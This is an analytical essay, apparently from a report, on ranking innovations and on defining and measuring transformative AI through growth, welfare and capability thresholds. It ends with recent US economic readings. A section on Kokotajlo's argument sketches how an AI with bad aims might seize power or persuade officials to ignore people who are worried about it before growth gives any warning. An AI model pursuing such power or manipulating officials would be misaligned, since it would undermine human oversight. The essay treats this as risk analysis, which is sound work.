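The panel's order comes from its actual ranking. The other two orders rest partly on the assumptions that semiconductors have saved the fewest lives and that fertiliser has added less to growth than semiconductors but more than penicillin. Both assumptions seem plausible.

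When a majority of the three measures decides each pair of innovations, the ranking is circular and no innovation comes first. Penicillin ranks above semiconductors on the panel and the count of lives, semiconductors rank above fertiliser on the panel and growth, and fertiliser ranks above penicillin on lives and growth.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for three voters choosing among three options. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny explain that results about voting carry over easily to decisions with several criteria if "voter" is replaced with "criterion".

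A different voting rule will not remove the difficulty altogether. In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about every possible method of turning several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions. Applied to measures of innovations, they are:

- The method works whatever rankings the measures produce.
- It always gives a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
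- If every measure puts one innovation above another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single measure always gets its way.
- The order of any two innovations depends only on how the measures rank those two, and not on where a third one comes.

Each condition sounds mild. Arrow proved that with three or more innovations no method can meet all five.

Awarding points violates the last condition. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the three innovations tie on six points each. The panel also ranked steam, just above fertiliser. If steam saved the fewest lives of the four and added less to growth than semiconductors but more than fertiliser, including it breaks the tie. With points running from four for first place to one for last, semiconductors score nine, penicillin eight, fertiliser seven and steam six, although the order of the original three on each measure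 is unchanged. Someone who wanted semiconductors to win could arrange it by choosing what else to put on the list.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) explores one exception to the theorem. It treats the tests in an AI benchmark as the voters, and argues that researchers often know in advance how the tests relate to one another. A method then doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's result no longer applies directly. The same could be true of innovations if their measures were related in a way that ruled out circles, but the plausible rankings of three famous innovations in the example above already produce a circle.

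Another way out is to use the amounts as well as the order. On lives saved, fertiliser scores eleven times as high as penicillin, but a ranking shows only that it scores higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Amartya Sen studied this possibility and found that the amounts must also be comparable with one another. For an index of innovations, that means deciding how many lives are worth as much as a tenth of a percentage point of growth. These exchange rates are the weights of the index, and choosing them brings back the original disagreement.

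It takes very little. In the comparison of three innovations, counting one measure twice is enough to decide the winner.

| Measure counted twice | Penicillin | Semiconductors | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *The Atlantic*'s panel | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Lives saved | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Contribution to growth | 7 | 9 | 8 |

People who disagreed about whether lives matter more than output will now disagree about the weights, and the argument may be harder to follow because the final score doesn't show it. Converting everything into money does not avoid this, because the value of a statistical life is itself a weight. Using it put statins above vitamin A only because richer patients can pay more.

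Grades look more promising, but each grade has to mean the same thing on every measure. An index could give each innovation a grade on each measure, say enormous, large or small, and then take the middle grade. With an odd number of measures, this meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. But somebody must decide whether 203 million lives deserves the same grade as 1.79 points of growth, which again means setting an exchange rate between them. If each measure can have its own standards for the grades, a result similar to Arrow's applies.

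The easiest of Arrow's conditions to give up is probably the ban on letting one measure always determine the ranking. Arrow called a voter with that power a dictator, and in an election the ban protects people who have a right to a say, which measures don't have. A health ministry can fairly rank innovations by life-years alone and ignore TFP, but it has to accept that its ranking is only about health and that a finance ministry's different list may be just as right.

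## Which measure each definition of transformative AI relies on

Definitions of transformative AI rely on different measures of importance, though few writers present this as a choice. Some use economic growth, some human welfare, and some the future judgement of historians. Others describe only what AI systems can do. Strictly, these don't measure importance, because they name an ability that the writer expects to have important effects.

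### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's short definition, which requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, concerns impact but names no measure of it. The longer version, which Karnofsky added because the short one left so much room for judgement, counts AI as transformative if it meets at least one of three tests:

- **Science:** it can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
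- **Wages:** it can do, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- **Driver:** it is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The wages test measures only what AI is capable of, so AI could pass before any employer had used it. The test can also either count jobs equally or weight them by wages. In a hypothetical world of 100 workers, 20 might earn $50,000 each in offices and 80 might earn $5,000 each on farms and in workshops. AI that could do only the office work would cover 20 per cent of the jobs but 71 per cent of the wages. It would pass, because Karnofsky accepts a majority of either.

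The driver test measures only impact, so nobody can apply it until the transition has happened and people broadly agree on its cause. The science test requires the AI system to have a certain ability, but it also requires the technology that the system could develop to become "widely credited" as the main driver of the transition. That second requirement depends on reputation, which expert panels and polls measure with conflicting results.

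Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. His expectation is an economic prediction, which economists still dispute. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's modest estimates of AI's near-term effect on productivity with models in which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth. It also cites Tom Davidson's recent work on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would make growth explode.

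Karnofsky meant his term to be less restrictive than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. AI that greatly accelerated a few important sciences could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. *Transformative AI*, an online reference entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes AGI and superintelligence, which refer to capabilities, from transformative AI, which refers to effects. This distinction fits only the short definition, because the wages test, which the entry also quotes, mentions no effects.

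### Muehlhauser's six series

For *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most basic to him, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to 1000 BC, and compared the changes before 1760 with those between 1800 and 2000.

| Measure | Before industrialisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Varied by about 5 years | Rose by about 36 years |
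| World GDP per head (1990 dollars) | 90 to 200 | 6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Fell steeply |
| Energy captured per person | Rose very slowly | Rose steeply from just after 1800 |
| War-making capacity | Small differences between eras | Rose far beyond all earlier levels |
| Share of people living in a democracy | About zero | Rose steeply |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general because historians have recorded wars unusually well, and because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can do the same with people and goods.

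The post-industrial gain in life expectancy is more than seven times the earlier variation. A universal cure for cancer would reportedly add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, about 8 per cent of that gain. Many wonderful innovations would therefore fall far short of it.

Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from how Muehlhauser filled gaps in the data. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew a gently rising line to represent what historians believe. His source on democracy starts in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading societies of West and East, and he guesses that worldwide energy use would show a gentler rise. These methods are rough, but better data would probably not change the main finding, because the difference between pre-industrial and modern figures is so large. Even the highest pre-industrial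 figure for GDP per head is about a thirtieth of the figure for 2000.

A more serious limit is that he found no usable long-run data on subjective well-being (such as happiness and a sense of purpose) or social well-being (such as trust and good relationships). He also gave up on estimating how many people lived in slavery, although he thought this might be the best measure of political freedom. The six series agree with one another, but they include only measures for which someone could reconstruct long-run data.

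He also assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the changes, a view he considered "quite plausibly wrong". Without that assumption, the table shows what happened after 1800 but not whether any innovation caused it.

Several of the series also have limits, which makes them harder to use as a yardstick for AI. The share of people in a democracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and extreme poverty cannot fall below zero. World life expectancy was about 66 in 2000, so AI would have to raise it to over 100 to match the industrial revolution's 36-year gain. A future transition could be just as large without being able to produce the same changes in these series.

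A transformative change could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser would begin to worry seriously about one if an event killed 15 per cent of the world's population within three decades. The Black Death killed about 10 per cent and had no lasting effect on his series. He adds that a global authoritarian regime could reverse the gains while killing far fewer people.

### Three levels of transformation

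Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone blamed much of the confusion on using one word for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels instead. They compared four earlier definitions, including political scientist Allan Dafoe's, which refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and complained that nobody had said what would count as radical.

| Level | Change that the AI could cause | Past example |
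|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, and extreme enough to change measures of progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

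Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Removing electricity now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade depend on it. Their test resembles a removal counterfactual, but Fogel imagined an America that had never had railways and had adapted to doing without them. In the electricity example, people lose a technology they have built their lives around, so the test will tend to make an established technology look more important.

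Irreversibility also doesn't show how large a technology's impact is. One of their examples of a technology that people cannot easily abandon is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still in use although better layouts probably exist. Distinguishing the keyboard from electricity, and electricity from the industrial revolution, therefore depends on the other two conditions, breadth and extremity.

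"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" suggests looking for a pervasive rise in productivity as a sign of breadth, though Ristuccia and Solomou did not find one for electricity. For extremity, the paper relies on long-run measures like those Muehlhauser charted.

None of the past examples of the top level is a single technology. Steam is the nearest candidate, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that it, or any other technology, produced change on that scale alone. They argue that AI may not be a single technology either, since it is arguably a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. This is fair, but it makes the top level easier to reach, because the more technologies people count as AI, the more of any transition they can credit to it.

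All three levels are defined by what the AI could do to society, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. A system can therefore belong to the top level even if it has changed nothing, and people who disagree about its level may have to wait decades to find out who was right.

### Definitions by growth rate

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, relied on a single measure, the rate of economic growth, in her 2020 report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. She explains in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that growth was roughly 0.1 per cent a year before the industrial revolution and 1 per cent after it. She therefore counts AI as transformative if it can make growth ten times faster.

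Her starting point was a world economy that doubles about every 25 years, as she said in another podcast, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Ten times faster means doubling every two and a half years:

$$2^{1/25} - 1 \approx 2.8\% \qquad\qquad 2^{1/2.5} - 1 \approx 32\%$$

Davidson used a similar threshold of 30 per cent annual growth in an Open Philanthropy report on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, list that threshold as one of several possible markers and say it is about ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age.

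Growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year is far faster than any growth the industrial revolution produced. Muehlhauser's source for GDP, the economist Bradford DeLong, estimates that world output per head rose from 300 dollars in 1850 to 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. It therefore grew by 1.6 per cent a year in the late nineteenth century and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth, and rose 22-fold over the 150 years. With a constant population, an economy growing at 20 per cent a year would achieve the same rise in 17 years, and one growing at 30 per cent in 12.

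These thresholds are so high because Cotra took "comparable" to mean that growth rises by the same multiple. If it meant reaching the same final rate, 1 per cent a year, the world met that threshold long ago. If it meant the same increase, 0.9 percentage points, growth would have to rise from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent.

Some economists use figures close to this last reading. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model one future in which AI resembles earlier information technology and another in which it resembles an industrial revolution. In the second, GDP per head grows by 4.1 per cent a year in 2100, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. They consider this consistent with past industrial revolutions. On their reading, AI could match the industrial revolution while reaching only about an eighth of Cotra's threshold.

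Forecasting websites have tended to use measures of capability. The best-known question on Metaculus is about when a general AI system will be able to outperform most people on a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the median forecast moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024. Organisers can settle such a question by testing a system, whereas they would have to wait for official statistics to settle a question about growth.

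### What the term means now

In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal doubted that any single indicator would have a sharp threshold for transformative AI. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), sets such a threshold. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

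The 2025 definition sets a much lower bar than tenfold growth in output. In the 1920s, total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing rose more than tenfold. If it had risen half as much across the whole economy, electricity would have met the definition, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it a level below the industrial revolution.

The definition could also miss a transformation. If firms bought enormous numbers of computers and robots to replace workers, output could grow very fast while TFP grew at an ordinary pace, because growth accounting would attribute the gain to capital.

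For a conference in September 2025, the same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, defined transformative AI by its capabilities. According to their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they told contributors to assume that a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems at least as good as the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The change of definition makes sense because an economist who assumes a growth explosion cannot then investigate whether AI would cause one.

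Other writers treat the two kinds of definition as interchangeable. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, then presents Karnofsky's short definition as equivalent. But Karnofsky's threshold is much lower. AI that could do 60 per cent of the world's paid work, as cheaply as people but no better, would meet his wages test but not the paper's definition.

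Speed is now a common part of the idea of transformative AI. The 2024 draft attributes to Karnofsky the condition that the transition must happen much faster than its predecessors, but he mentioned speed only as a possibility. On his wording, AI that remade the economy over 150 years would still count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) refers to change comparable to the industrial revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". Forbes (2026) reports a statement, organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others, that AI could drive a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in a vastly shorter time.

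Cotra now talks more about capabilities. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, she said there was a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. Her main milestone on the way to that is AI that beats the best human experts at any task they could do remotely on a computer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she and Lee debate another milestone, "self-sufficient AI", which is defined without reference to output or welfare as AI systems that could keep increasing their own population if every human died.

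### The trouble with the two revolutions

The agricultural and industrial revolutions may not belong together at the top of one scale, though every definition that compares AI with both assumes they do. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky guesses that the quality of life fell when people took up farming, from about 10,000 BC. Before then, most people had probably lived in small nomadic groups without formal rulers. In settled farming societies, leaders held far more power, slavery became common, and violent death rates roughly doubled.

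He found no clear gain for the average person to offset this. Children seem to have died at similar rates before farming and for thousands of years afterwards. Men were about 1.60 to 1.68 metres tall before farming, hardly shorter than European men many centuries later.

Karnofsky holds this view tentatively. Today's hunter-gatherers live about 35 years on average, much like Swedes in the eighteenth century, but some studies of ancient remains put prehistoric life expectancy nearer 20. If those studies are right, farming may have made people healthier. He also has no evidence about friendship, mental health or happiness in either period.

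Farming did support more people. According to one data set, the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 10 million in 7000 BC. Like fertiliser, farming ranks very high by the number of people it kept alive, but it may rank as a harm by how well they lived. It would also fail any fixed growth threshold, because the population grew by only 0.03 per cent a year.

"Comparable to the agricultural revolution" therefore cannot mean a comparable gain in welfare. When Karnofsky first paired the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he described them as "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". That description is closer to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's idea of irreversible change than to any of the usual measures of importance.

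The industrial revolution is easier to measure but harder to compare with a single technology, because it was a cluster of innovations. Probably no technology in Britain before 1830 would pass Karnofsky's driver test, since even steam had added almost nothing to productivity growth by then. Muehlhauser points out that Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing. AI could likewise be essential to a future transition but achieve little without the other necessary conditions.

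The industrial revolution's top ranking also depends on measuring the change in the growth rate. On DeLong's estimates, world output per head more than tripled in the nineteenth century but rose almost tenfold in the twentieth, so a ranking by the size of the gain would put the century of electricity and computers first.

### Three ways to repair the definition

There are three ways to replace the vague comparison. A definition could call AI transformative if it causes a large change on most of a list of measures. It could instead require a large change on at least one of them, as Dafoe's "welfare, wealth or power" does. Or it could define transformative AI by capability, as Karnofsky's wages test does. Each gives odd answers in some cases.

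| Case | Most measures | Any one measure | Wages test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | Counts | Counts | Does not apply |
| Agricultural revolution | Doubtful | Counts, on population | Does not apply |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Does not count | Counts, on people fed | Does not apply |
| Nuclear weapons | Does not count | Counts, on explosive power | Does not apply |
| AI that could do most jobs, but that governments ban | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
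| AI surveillance that makes a world dictatorship permanent | Doubtful | Counts, on political freedom | Does not count |

The profile works well for excluding important but limited innovations. It is harder to apply when the measures move in different directions, and history is little help here because all of Muehlhauser's series turned upwards together. For example, a permanent world dictatorship might raise output and energy use while ending democracy. Few changes would matter more, but a rule that required improvement on every measure would exclude it, so the profile has to count large changes for the worse as well.

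A rule that accepts any one measure covers the dictatorship but also too many other cases, and it becomes easier to satisfy as measures are added. If each of six measures independently had a 10 per cent chance of showing a large change because of bad data or some unrelated cause, the chance of at least one false positive would be 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶).

The wages test avoids both problems and doesn't require deciding how much of a transition AI caused. It is probably the easiest of the three for people with different values to agree on, since they don't have to decide whether lives matter more than output. But it counts AI that nobody is allowed to use and misses narrow systems with enormous effects. Karnofsky added the driver test to catch those narrow systems, but that test brings back the comparison with the two revolutions.

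A capability test also has to say which tasks it covers. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object in their 2024 draft that the set of tasks people do keeps changing, and that machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list at the jobs of 2016. But slow progress will eventually get through a fixed list. If ordinary automation took until 2150 to cover half of the work of 2016, and people moved into new jobs as it went, AI would pass the wages test without growth ever rising above its usual rate. A deadline would prevent that, but somebody would have to choose the date.

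## Growth, productivity and welfare statistics as thresholds and warning signs

A definition of transformative AI based on growth or welfare is only as good as the statistic behind it. Whether that statistic could also serve as a warning depends on four tests:

- Does it move early, before the change that matters?
- How often does it give a false alarm?
- Can people measure it promptly, without large revisions later?
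- Can anyone game it, by moving the number without changing what it stands for?

A statistic that arrives late cannot serve as a warning, but it can still have other uses. Gaming becomes a problem once a statistic has consequences. For example, if a law applied to AI companies only after productivity growth passed some level, the companies would have a reason to keep their best systems for internal use, where little of the effect would show up in national output.

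### Watching productivity in 1800

The industrial revolution is the obvious case for these tests. Besides his estimates for steam, Crafts set out growth accounts for the whole British economy, which split GDP growth into contributions from capital, labour and TFP.

| Period | GDP growth (% a year) | TFP (points a year) | Labour (points a year) | Capital (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
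| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1831–73 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1873–99 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1899–1913 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Productivity growth would have been hard to notice in 1800, because at 0.30 per cent a year productivity rises only 6 per cent in twenty years. GDP growth would have been a better signal, since it nearly tripled after 1780. But more workers and more capital accounted for 0.8 of the extra 1.1 percentage points, so an observer could reasonably have attributed the increase to a growing population.

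How long it takes to notice a change depends on how noisy the statistic is. Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and its average rises by Δ. Averaging over T years shrinks the noise to σ/√T. If we ask for the rise to be at least twice that, the wait is:

$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If σ is 2 percentage points, which is only a guess, a rise of 0.30 points would take about 180 years to detect, a rise of 0.75 points about 28 years, and a rise of 3 points two years. A jump from 3 to 30 per cent would be obvious in the first year. Growth statistics could therefore almost immediately confirm the kind of explosion Cotra and Davidson describe, but they would be very slow to confirm a repeat of what happened in Britain.

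Nobody had these figures in 1800, and historians have since revised them heavily. In 1981 the standard estimates put TFP growth at 1.3 per cent a year in 1800–30, more than four times the current figure for 1780–1831. The table also gives a misleading sign of a slowdown. Crafts calls the apparent collapse in TFP growth after 1899 deceptive because it depends on which years begin and end each period. A time-series analysis finds a slight weakening at most.

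### When fertiliser, electricity and computers would have registered

If the threshold were the number of people fed by synthetic nitrogen, fertiliser would have crossed it only after 1950, nearly four decades after the first factory opened. It might never have crossed a threshold based on total factor productivity (TFP). Electricity would have shown up in the productivity figures in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

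Computers are the most instructive of the three because they were already contributing a good deal to productivity growth before their effect was visible in the headline figure. American labour productivity grew by 1.36 per cent a year in 1974–90, and information technology accounted for half of that growth.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | From information technology (points) | From everything else (points) |
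|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 | 0.64 |

The contribution of everything else hardly changed, so information technology explains the whole acceleration after 1995. But when Solow complained in 1987 that he couldn't see computers in the statistics, the total was well below its post-war average. The split in the table would have been a much better indicator than the total, but economists published it only around 2000.

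AI's effect on growth could be hidden in the same way. Baily and colleagues point out that today's growth trend already includes gains from earlier information technology, and that those gains are fading. If the earlier technology's contribution to annual growth falls from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points while AI's rises from zero to 0.5, total growth stays the same.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

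In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for whether computing was about to push economic growth above 20 per cent a year, the point he calls a singularity.

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers and software) and labour, meaning how readily firms can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is below one, workers become the bottleneck. Computers can improve as fast as they like, and growth still sinks towards the growth of the workforce. If it is above one, firms shift their spending towards computers, and capital's share of income climbs towards 100 per cent. Output is then proportional to capital, and since capital is itself made out of output, growth feeds on itself:

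$$g_t = h + s\,\frac{Y_t}{K_t} - \delta$$

Here g is the growth rate of output, h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Y/K, output per unit of capital, grows at rate h, so g keeps rising. For example, with h at 10 per cent, s at 20 per cent, δ at 5 per cent and Y/K starting at 0.5, growth starts at 15 per cent a year. It reaches 32 per cent after ten years and 79 per cent after twenty.

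Growth is much slower early in this process. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year. Growth took about 70 years to become extremely fast. Workers' share of income shrank, but by year 80 their wages were growing by 200 per cent a year.

He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

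| Measure | What an approaching singularity predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous, roughly one |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Failed: slower since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Passed, but about 100 years away |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Passed, but over 100 years away |
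| Productivity growth outside computing, in case official figures miss gains | Accelerating | Failed |

The "100 years" comes from extending a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. The share had been rising by 0.47 points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent in about 2100. But the model itself predicts that the share will rise slowly at first and then faster, so extending a straight line from the early years will always put the singularity too late. The tests are better evidence that no dramatic change was under way in 2015 than that none would come by 2050. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complained that the method relies on "a relatively small amount of pretty short-term data" and an opinionated model.

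The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a running version of Nordhaus's tests. *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of his six measures. It leaves out the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and gains that official accounts miss because data on them are, by definition, hard to find. The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it isn't sure which way the ratio should move, so the ratio is not much use as a test. The ratio might rise at first if machines multiply before they raise output much, but it should eventually fall as each machine produces more.

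The lab added measures such as interest rates, electricity generation and the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. On 1 July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Output, TFP and labour productivity were among the neutral ones. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

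Its ratings compare each series with simulations based on data up to 2019. A reading above 80 per cent of the simulated values is mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent is strong. Even if nothing unusual were happening, each indicator would have about a 20 per cent chance of showing mild or strong evidence, and two or three of the twelve would do so on average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a transformation is under way, and that a given indicator would certainly detect it. If that indicator shows mild or strong evidence, the chance of a transformation rises only to 36 per cent, because the indicator would correctly signal one 10 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 18 per cent of the time (a fifth of the remaining 90 per cent).

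Six positive indicators look more impressive than that, but they overlap, and the simulations hold each series flat at its 2010 level. A series that keeps rising as it did before 2010 will therefore count as evidence. The two indicators rated "strong", capital's share of income and software and research in the capital stock, are both long-running, unbroken trends that would fit a world with or without an approaching transformation.

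Real interest rates are the most interesting addition because they should rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so lenders would demand a higher return before any growth arrived. The lab rated interest rates as neutral in an earlier version of the tracker and as mild evidence by July. But government borrowing and worries about inflation can also raise them, and bond prices reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong.

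### Could the decisive events come before growth?

All this assumes that growth is worth watching for, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that it mostly isn't. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thinks there is a good chance that it comes years before world output speeds up.

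Both events follow from advances in AI after some delay. If the abilities that raise growth arrive in year c_G and take ℓ_G years to show up in output, and the abilities that cause a point of no return arrive in year c_P and take ℓ_P years, then growth gives a warning only if:

$$c_G + \ell_G + m < c_P + \ell_P$$

where m is the time statisticians need to report it. For example, suppose AI that could automate most work arrives in 2030, takes five years to spread through the economy and another year to show in the figures. AI capable of seizing power arrives in 2033 and needs two years. The economically useful AI came three years earlier, and the warning still comes a year too late.

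Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect ℓ_P to be the shorter delay. Raising world output means designing products, building factories and getting past incumbents, and AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction. Wars can be quick; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not need to win a war if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring the people worried about it.

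Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while growth in world output only picked up around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700, citing figures in which world population growth rose from 0.09 to 0.18 per cent a year by then, and to 0.41 per cent by 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held. The British accounts support his order of events, since growth there rose after 1780, well before 1850 but still eighty years after the conquests he has in mind. He warns against relying on the analogy too heavily, and a few European empires are a small sample.

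Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects economic growth to speed up before extremely powerful AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasons that before anyone builds such a system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one. If the extremely powerful system could transform the economy, the slightly worse one should already be changing it a lot. He therefore forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to miss.

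That forecast can fail even if Christiano is right about the technology. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of sectors like housing and medicine. AI could then improve step by step, as he expects, while adding very little to growth. The disagreement depends on whether the same abilities make AI both profitable and dangerous, and whether businesses can adopt it as fast as someone could misuse it. Economic history is evidence only about the speed of adoption, and it supports Kokotajlo's view, since steam and electricity both took decades to spread.

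Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect a long delay, but they find it reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They think this slowness also limits the harm, since a system can do little damage until people give it power over something that matters. They and Kokotajlo agree that economic output will lag behind what AI can do, but disagree about whether the danger will lag too.

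The gap between them has narrowed a little. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI far more general than today's, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They now disagree mainly about when it will arrive, and a statistic that lags by decades will come too late to settle that.

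### The readings in late 2026

The latest American figures are good, and none is anywhere near a threshold for transformative AI.

| Statistic | Latest reading | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Output per hour, change over a year | 2.4%, first put at 2.1% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Workers' share of business output | 52.7% | The lowest since 1947 |
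| Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% | Above half in every full year since 1929 |
| TFP growth, 2025 | 0.8% (preliminary) | 0.6% a year in 2007–19 |

The growth figure comes from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It is an annual rate, the growth that a year of such quarters would produce. Output rose by 1.1 per cent over the three months. Quarterly rates vary widely. Growth was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

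AI was part of the reason, mainly because companies were spending money on it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for business investment as a whole. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never proves useful. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed roughly 90 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of such investment.

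These figures also show that early estimates can be unreliable. The government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, and raised it to 4.3 four weeks later. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that much of the extra investment came from new data on software prices. Statisticians had changed their estimate of how much software the money bought, so companies had not necessarily spent more on it. Computer prices raised the same problem earlier.

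The productivity figures changed even more. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour had risen by 2.1 per cent over the year. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), issued on 8 December, raised this to 2.4 per cent, and raised the quarterly rate from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent. That is the fastest quarter since 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid people out of work and so made the average remaining worker look more productive. Because the last comparable rise had that cause, it is hard to read much into this one.

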